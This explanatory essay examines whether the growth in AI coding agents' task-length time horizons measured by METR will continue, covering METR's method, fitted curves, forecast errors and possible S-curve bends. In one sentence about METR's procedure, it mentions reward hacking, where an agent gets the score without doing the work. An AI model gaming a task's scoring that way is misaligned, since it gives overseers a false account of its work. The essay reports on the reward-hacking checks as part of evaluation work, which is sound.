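# Whether progress in AI coding agents will stay on trend, and how to plan tools and infrastructure while that is unknown

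## What is being extrapolated: coding agents and the length of task they complete

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, runs commands, sees the results and goes on to the next step until it stops. For example, it might open a codebase, reproduce a bug, edit four files, run the tests, see two of them fail and try again. The term doesn't cover a chatbot that writes one function on request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial coding agents.

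A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, which some engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands the model writes, and feeds the output back to it.

Scaffolds are one part of the infrastructure people build around coding agents. Test suites automatically check whether a change to the code works. Evaluations measure what an agent can do before anyone relies on it. Permission systems limit which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach, and logging systems record its actions. All of this runs on computing capacity, which can mean a few rented processors or a data centre. Some of this infrastructure takes an afternoon to build and some takes years, and the value of most of it depends on what agents can do by the time it is ready.

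Anyone who builds tools or infrastructure for coding agents needs some view of how capable the agents will become. A common starting point is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. The chart plots each model's release date against the length of software task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. That length has doubled every few months for years.

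### How METR gets a number for each model

The chart shows each model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours.

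METR's summary of its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives an empirical and an intuitive reason to measure tasks by how long they take human experts. That time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Agents also seemed to fail more because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked the knowledge for any single step. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier jump than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

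METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new systems, describes the procedure. The procedure starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Many come from HCAST, some from RE-Bench (a smaller set of machine-learning research problems), and the shortest from SWAA. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

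METR then measures how long people take. It hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons that had little to do with the task. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

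METR next pairs the model with a scaffold and tunes the combination on a small set of practice tasks. It then launches six independent runs on every task in a separate test set, capping the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. Human reviewers check runs that software or staff have flagged as possible reward hacks, where the agent got the score without doing the work, and re-score them where needed. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

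What METR has at this point is a cloud of points: human time on one axis, the agent's success rate on the other. Through it METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. Write t for the human time, h for the 50% horizon and b for the steepness of the decline. The predicted chance of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half for any b, so METR reads off h as the 50% horizon. For any other success rate p, the formula rearranges to t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b), which puts the 80% horizon at h × (1/4)^(1/b). With a large b, the agent is reliable up to some length and useless soon after, while a small b means its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer.

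Measured success rates have fallen gradually as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio between the two is nearly 11, which implies a b of about 0.58. With that value, the formula gives a predicted success rate of about 71% on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 22% on a forty-hour task. The model is therefore predicted to fail some tasks much shorter than five hours and complete some that are much longer.

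The 80% figure isn't really an independent measurement, because two parameters have to describe the whole fitted curve. Nine months after publication, one of the paper's main authors explained in a note for METR that better performance on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent got no worse at anything. This is a reason to use the 80% values with some care, although they have grown at a similar pace to the 50% values.

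METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples the task families, tasks and runs many times, refits the curve each time and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. These intervals have historically extended about a factor of two in each direction and are wider for the newest models.

### The values so far

METR has changed its suite twice, and a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from. The original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228. METR added 73 tasks, revised 53, and dropped 15 that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

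METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. On the same original tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes under the old system to 78 under the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These shifts are all well within the error bars. But two of the five models METR compared, o3 and GPT-4o, scored significantly higher under the old system, which METR took as reasonable evidence that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

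The values for models after January 2026 come from three sources. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as of April. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) covers the newest models, relaying reporting by the technology publication The Information.

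| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
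| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range | Faster, Please! |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a human work week | | Faisal |

The table's rows are not perfectly comparable because the January figures predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026. METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps the curve's parameters from taking extreme values. The fix lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the true step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 is a little larger than the table shows.

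According to the same page, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on TH1.1, and Mythos Preview's measurement is right at that limit. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a chart on which the model's horizon at 80% success was about 4 hours. But that value is within the range where the suite has plenty of tasks.

The 2025 paper found that the length of task agents can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR refitted the trend in January 2026, using the old values for models before 2023 and the new ones after, the doubling time was about the same, at 196 days. Growth was faster in more recent periods. The doubling time was 131 days from 2023 onwards on TH1.1, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days from 2024 onwards.

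Part of that speed-up comes from changes to the tasks. On the original suite, the same two windows gave 165 and 109 days. Adding and fixing tasks lowered the horizons of the GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the suite now measures something slightly different, but it still thinks the new suite is better. A reasonable revision of the task list moved the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, with hardly any change in the models.

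### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a third version, TH2, to deal with the ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents TH2 as part of a wider set of evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research. The paper's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original, as well as more open-ended ones. Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

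The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can score. The best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports from The Information. This doubling time is about 110 days, between the 89-day figure from January and the 131-day one.

The "work week" is a rounded, third-hand figure. Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. If that means what it meant in TH1.1, few people have done those tasks. METR's error bars were a factor of two each way even when the task suite was well matched to the models, so the figure is probably compatible with anything from half a week to two weeks.

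Two rough checks suggest the figure is plausible. If the horizon doubled every four months from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would reach 40 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose chart Naam reproduces, estimated that the strongest available models complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He worked from Anthropic's internal capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. His estimate is weaker confirmation than it seems, since any conversion from an index to hours relies on METR's earlier horizons, but it doesn't depend on the new tasks.

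METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months. Both press accounts mistakenly give the original figure as four months, which is the pace of the more recent stretch. A reader who compares four months with 3.6 will see almost no change, although the trend has sped up considerably since the paper came out.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent can run by itself. Confusing the two is the most common mistake in reading METR's chart, and METR addresses it first in its list of questions and answers. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task might take an agent a couple of hours. If an agent runs all night on something trivial, we learn nothing about its horizon.

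A long task, in METR's sense, is work like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the last one. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one, so an agent that solves them all has not shown a long time horizon.

METR compares agents with contractors who, like the agents, had never seen the code before. An engineer who has worked on a project for three years would be much quicker at the same job, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take an experienced employee less than a day.

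It doesn't correspond to a share of jobs either. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR's tasks have neither. The 2025 paper itself listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring, the absence of other agents to coordinate or compete with, and loose limits on resources. Witkin opens a much harsher critique, *Against the METR graph*, with these differences.

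Horizons also vary widely by subject. In the follow-up work that the METR note cites, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Within software, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. This is surprising because price should roughly track hours of work, and the note says the reason is unclear.

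The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is fairly good news for a team that uses the same agent every day, because people can learn which kinds of task fall into which group.

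But it isn't sensible to hand over every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon. The METR note points out that some work, where errors are serious and hard to spot, needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. The horizon at that level is currently unknown. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 22 seconds, but that figure isn't credible because it comes from extending a two-parameter curve far beyond the data used to fit it. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost none of them broken, and METR's whole suite had only 228 tasks.

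For the same reason, doubling an agent's time horizon does not halve the human work. Even if the agent needs half as many interventions, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each may take a person longer to fix.

### Two years ahead at three rates

If growth is exponential, one more formula is enough for a projection. Let h0 be the horizon today, D the doubling time and T the time from now. Then

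h(T) = h0 × 2^(T/D)

The table shows projections two years ahead, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026. The last column gives the date when the horizon reaches 167 hours, which METR counts as one month of human work.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times | about 130 hours | spring 2028 |
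| 4 months | 64 times | about 770 hours | May 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 102 times | about 1,200 hours | April 2027 |

If task length doubles every seven months, agents in early 2028 would succeed half the time on tasks a bit over three working weeks long. If it doubles every 3.6 months, those tasks would be more than seven months long. Any of the three rates could reasonably be called "the trend". The slowest is based on the longest record, and the two faster ones are based on the most recent data. Even at the slowest rate, agents would reach one-month tasks in 2028, two years earlier than in the original paper's straight-line extrapolation.

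How much the exact doubling time matters depends on how far ahead one is planning. Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every four adds more than 400 hours to the projected task length within two years, but it brings the one-month mark forward by only about six weeks.

The starting value is also uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that range becomes 320 to 4,200 hours by February 2028, which is wider than the spread between the three rates. The low end now looks unlikely, because getting from 5 hours in February to a work week in September would have required the horizon to double about every ten weeks, faster than METR has reported for any period. Over longer spans, the doubling time becomes the main source of uncertainty. After three years, the slowest and fastest rates give horizons that differ by a factor of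 29.

It is also unclear what a horizon of 770 or 1,200 hours would mean. People rarely do a task that long alone. They ask colleagues, get feedback from a manager and change course along the way. When the note was written, every task in METR's suite was self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person. According to the note, there is therefore no way to tell from the data whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project with normal supervision, or could do the job with no supervision at all.

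## The case for expecting the trend to continue

The simplest argument for extrapolating METR's chart is that growth has continued even as the methods behind it changed. Up to GPT-4 in 2023, models improved mainly through more pretraining, which meant training larger models to predict more text. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Since then developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer. Across these changes, the time horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, according to Lee, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

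The growth sped up when developers turned to methods other than pretraining, which suggests that it did not depend on pretraining alone. People who trust the trend infer that it depends on something broader than any one technique, such as the money and research effort going into these systems, and that when one method stops producing gains, developers will put their effort into another. They think anyone who expects a break should be able to say what will cause it and roughly when. Without a known cause, in their view, it is better to assume that next year's growth will look like last year's.

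METR had an unusually good chance to look for such a cause when it worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's finding that nothing in algorithms, computing power or data seemed likely to slow progress much over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Outsiders can't check the finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding is still useful evidence, but it covers only one company and one year.

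The trend's persistence through two changes of method is a good reason to expect the time horizon to keep growing, but a weak guide to how fast. Two changes is a small sample, and the growth rate varied. The time horizon grew about fourfold a year between GPT-4 and o1, and about twelvefold a year between o1 and GPT-5.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of claims about language models, attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and scaffolds, and less to larger models, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. If he is right, this looks like another change of method, and the horizon kept growing through it. But he is also correct that nobody has shown the curves will continue.

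### What other technologies suggest

Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this kind of extrapolation on other technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past date, they forecast later costs from the five most recent yearly changes and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

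Their model is a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, meaning the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation s. If you fit an ordinary trend line instead, you assume that shocks fade, so a technology that jumps ahead one year should fall back towards the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the next year's progress starts from wherever the last year ended.

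To forecast k years ahead, you take the latest value and add k times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. The forecast can go wrong because k new shocks will arrive, which contributes a variance of k × s². It can also go wrong because the drift estimate is off. That estimate has a variance of s²/m, and multiplying the drift by k multiplies the variance by k². Together,

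variance of the forecast error = s² × (k + k²/m)

For a two-year forecast from seven years of data, the bracket comes to 2 + 4/7, or about 2.6. The 2 comes from future shocks, which no amount of past data would remove, and the 4/7 comes from uncertainty about the drift. The two terms become equal when the forecast period is as long as the record, which is roughly the case when METR's trend since 2023 is projected three years forward.

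Applying this to time horizons requires a value for s, and METR's series is too short to estimate it precisely. The two growth rates above, fourfold and twelvefold, suggest an s of about 0.5 in natural logarithms. But Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also noisier. Their fitted relationship gives an s of about 0.9 for something that doubles every seven months, though this extrapolates beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data.

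The table uses both values and assumes seven years of data. A typical error here is one standard deviation in either direction. The figures in brackets give this error in calendar time, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

| Forecast reaches | Typical error if s = 0.5 | Typical error if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | factor of 1.7 (3 months) | factor of 2.6 (6 months) |
| 2 years | factor of 2.2 (5 months) | factor of 4.2 (8 months) |
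| 3 years | factor of 2.8 (6 months) | factor of 6.4 (11 months) |

These large errors in task length correspond to fairly modest errors in dates. The horizon in two years could easily be four times the projected length or a quarter of it, but at this pace that would put the projection off by only eight months. A plan that needs agents to handle one-month tasks at some point in 2027 or 2028 is therefore much safer than one that needs them to do so in a particular three-month period.

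The true errors are probably larger than the table's. In Farmer and Lafond's data, good years tended to follow good years, and squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts. That would raise the two-year error in the right-hand column from a factor of 4.2 to almost 8, or about a year of progress. The formula also treats the latest value as exact, but METR's measurements have wide error bars.

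A result about costs also may not carry over to task length. Farmer and Lafond say that finding a unit that means the same thing over time is a problem throughout technology forecasting, and METR has already changed its task suite twice. Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved as they used more years of history, up to at least 16. That would favour METR's slow long-run rate over the recent fast one if the underlying rate had been stable, but for coding agents it probably hasn't been.

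### Why task length might grow exponentially

It would be easier to trust the trend if we knew why task length grows this way. The best-known proposal builds on the observation by Bloom and colleagues that agents mostly struggle with stringing steps together. Suppose that a task has n steps and the agent has the same chance P of failing irrecoverably at each one. Its chance of completing the task is

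(1 − P)^n

and this falls to one half at about n = 0.69/P. With a 2% failure rate, the agent has even odds on a task of 34 steps. With 1%, it has even odds on 69 steps. Going from 98% to 99% reliability looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps, yet it doubles the length of task. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the time horizon doubles at the same intervals.

The philosopher Toby Ord showed that a constant failure rate fits METR's original data reasonably well, but it doesn't fit every model. A constant rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview came close to that, at about a quarter, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was only an eleventh. A constant failure rate also gives very different predictions from METR's fitted curve for long tasks. It gives Opus 4.5 a 0.3% chance of completing a forty-hour task, while METR's curve gives 22%.

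A natural fix is to treat P as the share of steps that an agent can't do at all, rather than its chance of making a mistake on any given step. Only some tasks then contain an impossible step, which matches GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on most tasks near its horizon. Longer tasks are harder because they are more likely to include something the agent hasn't learned.

One suggested reason why the share of impossible steps would halve on a schedule is that errors follow a power law, falling by a fixed proportion each time the amount of relevant training data doubles. Developers have increased training data roughly exponentially, so errors would fall exponentially too. The idea is plausible because such power laws are common in machine learning. For coding agents it is still a conjecture, since the main evidence is that two quantities have both grown fast, which plenty of other explanations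 would also fit. If it is right, the trend will last only as long as data and computing power keep growing as they have.

For other technologies, extrapolating from inputs has not given much better forecasts than extrapolating from dates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, with Wright's law, in which they fall by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The two forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Extrapolating from inputs is most useful when they grow faster or slower than usual, because the two methods then give different forecasts.

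Progress could also be faster than exponential. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that people can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job but routinely break a month of work into pieces. Many projects of several person-months may be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others, and the measured horizon would rise sharply.

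Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, doubts that this will fully work. Splitting a six-month project into parts that can be done without understanding the whole might take two months. The published figures don't show the effect yet, since METR's latest doubling time is slightly longer than the shortest one it reported in January, though the two come from different task suites.

### How past forecasts have done

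On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, her median estimate. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her median because growth might have sped up.

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at half of Cotra's median forecast. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take more than eight hours, it completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On 5 March, less than two months after making her forecast, Cotra wrote that it was far too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

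If the work-week figure that Faisal relays is right, GPT-6 Astra reached her original 80th percentile in September, nearly four months early. But her revised forecast may turn out too high, since one more doubling by the end of December would give about 80 hours. She made the revision in response to a single, very noisy measurement, and she said at the time that she didn't take the number literally.

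Trend lines alone would have done better or worse depending on the choice of line. Starting from the 5.3 hours of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the three doubling times that METR (2026) published in January give these values for early September:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Projected horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 14 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 24 hours |
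| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 48 hours |

If the true figure for GPT-6 Astra is between half a week and two weeks, both of the faster lines fit it and the long-run line doesn't. The original seven-month trend misses by more when it starts earlier. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, it predicts 6.6 hours by September 2026, about a sixth of what METR measured. Over 19 months, that error is much larger than an s of 0.5 would normally produce but fairly ordinary for an s of 0.9, which is a reason to prefer the wider errors in the earlier table.

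Progress was faster than sceptics who expected a slowdown had forecast, and also faster than the best-known trend line implied. Growth was exponential, as that trend line predicted, but at a higher rate.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also had trouble predicting the rate of progress. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted, and the group moved its dates later. Then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that agentic coding had progressed faster than they expected. They cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep using even if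 that meant laying off all its human software engineers.

The group still considered the time horizon the best single piece of evidence on when coding would be automated. By August, though, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) referred to the method's "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear what time horizon, if any, would be long enough for agents to replace a company's engineers, and forecasters disagree about how much faster than exponentially the horizon will grow.

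The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

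Other forecasters who follow the field closely were also surprised. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given the acceleration about a 4% chance. He also reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

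Even people known for short timelines had been too cautious. But their revised forecasts are still untested, since none of the 2027 dates has arrived. METR itself would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters moved their dates later one year and much earlier the next, so they are responding strongly to recent data, and there is a fair chance they will move the dates again.

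Naam argues that these projections badly overstate what agents achieve in real work, but still calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many cases. That is a reasonable assessment of their forecasts of benchmark results, which make up nearly all of their record.

### The trends nobody remembers

Trends can look more reliable than they are because people remember the ones that lasted. Many people know of Moore's law, but few could name a trend that flattened within a few years. The belief that trends usually continue may therefore come partly from which trends we talk about.

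Farmer and Lafond's sample has some of this problem. They dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for lack of significant improvement, judging this from the full records, which a forecaster in the past could not have seen. Nuclear electricity, whose costs rose, was among the 13. Many of their chemical series also stop around 1972, because they come from a book published that year, so any later stall would be missing from the data.

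This effect is limited, though, because a technology that improved quickly and then stalled would usually still show a significant improvement over its whole record, and so would stay in the sample. Farmer and Lafond report several clear breaks of trend in their data, and their measured errors include these breaks. The 13 exclusions are mostly things like corn and crude oil, whose costs barely moved. Coding agents are different, since the best time horizon has grown several hundredfold since GPT-4.

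METR's chart raises the same worry. There are many ways to measure AI, and this one became famous partly because its line was so straight. The fairest test uses only models released after METR published the chart in March 2025, because METR can't have chosen its measure to fit them. Since then, the best horizon has grown from about one hour to about forty, which is more than five doublings. METR revised its tasks during that period, so this test is imperfect too. It also covers only about a year and a half. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the growth rate becomes the main source of error in any forecast that extends further ahead than that.

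## The case that the curve will bend, and what the data can show

Time horizons cannot grow exponentially forever in a finite world. If they keep doubling every four months from GPT-6 Astra's roughly 40 hours, a human work week, agents will complete tasks as long as a human career by 2030. The chart will stop making sense well before 2039, when a single task would take more work than everyone employed on Earth does in a year.

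This argument is correct, but it only gives a latest possible date for the bend, which is too far off to help anyone decide on a data centre or a test suite. It was also correct in March 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, and horizons have grown almost 700-fold since. Planning around the argument requires an estimate of how high the ceiling is.

The time horizon may have no ceiling, even though chips, electricity and money are finite, because it compares agents with people. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors accepted that there is a good argument for artificial general intelligence having an infinite time horizon. If an agent could do anything a person could, no task would be too long for it. The horizon would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because exponential growth never reaches infinity.

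### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

The usual model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve. Let h be the horizon today, K the ceiling, and r the growth rate the horizon would have if there were no ceiling. The actual growth rate is then

r(1 − h/K)

While h is tiny compared with the ceiling K, 1 − h/K is almost 1 and growth looks exponential. The percentage growth rate falls to half its original value when h reaches half of K, and approaches zero as h nears K. If D is the doubling time without a ceiling, the doubling time at any moment is D/(1 − h/K).

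The table assumes a horizon of 40 hours today and a D of four months.

| Ceiling | Doubling time today | Time until half the ceiling | Horizon in one year | Horizon in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's horizon | 4.4 months | 13 months | 190 hours | 350 hours |
| 100 times | 4.04 months | 26 months | 300 hours | 1,600 hours |
| 1,000 times | 4.004 months | 40 months | 320 hours | 2,400 hours |
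| None | 4 months | never | 320 hours | 2,600 hours |

METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, or about 3.5 to 5.3 months. Every value in the second column is well inside that interval, so nobody can use the doubling time to distinguish between these futures, even though their horizons two years from now differ by a factor of seven.

A bend would be even harder to detect than this comparison suggests, because METR's figure is an average over several years, and for most of that time the horizon was far below any of these ceilings. With the lowest ceiling in the table, today's horizon would be only 10% shorter than under pure exponential growth. That would lengthen the average doubling time since GPT-4 by about 2%, or two to three days.

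Estimating the ceiling from a measured doubling time is just as hard. Suppose we knew that D was exactly 4 months. A current doubling time of 4.8 months would put the ceiling at 6 times today's horizon, and one of 4.2 months would put it at 21 times. A doubling time of exactly 4 months, only six days shorter than 4.2 months, would mean no ceiling at all.

METR says it did not fit a logistic curve to its data partly because, with only the left side of the curve available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". It also calls the logistic a poor fit because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing down. This argument is weaker, since the early part of a logistic curve with a distant ceiling is practically the same as an exponential and must fit about as well. The lack of a slowdown so far is evidence against a ceiling close to today's horizon, but only very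 weak evidence against one ten times higher.

The date of the bend depends on the ceiling much less than the final horizon does. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the halfway point by about 13 months, because the horizon grows exponentially. A 100-fold error in the ceiling therefore shifts the estimated date of the bend by a little over two years.

### Two attempts to find the shape in the data

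In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) claimed that the bend had already begun. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer hours each month, fell on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

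That comparison isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominate the fit, and missing GPT-2's horizon of about a second by a factor of ten adds almost nothing to the total error. Their curve also has three parameters, while the exponential has two, and they scored both on the same data they used for fitting. They said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own.

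Later models have gone past this curve. A logistic curve reaches its inflection at half its ceiling, and the best horizon METR had measured by June 2025 was one and a half to two hours, depending on the task suite. The implied ceiling is therefore only about three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in the data used to fit the curve, scored 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours on the new suite in the same month the paper came out.

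Their second model, which is based on a better idea, treats the horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers add through further training, each with its own S-curve. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, growth looks exponential because a new technique takes off just as the previous one levels off, and that growth ends when developers stop finding new techniques.

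People who trust the trend take the same history as a sign that growth doesn't depend on any one technique. Both readings fit the past equally well. The two sides disagree about whether another technique as important as reasoning will arrive in time, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle that.

This model's forecast has also failed, though. It stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026 and then flattens, but by September that trend was about six times too low. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of identical, evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially, then more slowly, and then levels off. The growth rate in that simplified version can only fall, because each component's contribution only shrinks, but METR's measured rate rose after 2024.

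METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had raised the similar possibility that training models to act as agents had given a one-time boost in 2024 and 2025, after which growth would slow. METR thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it, and has been right so far.

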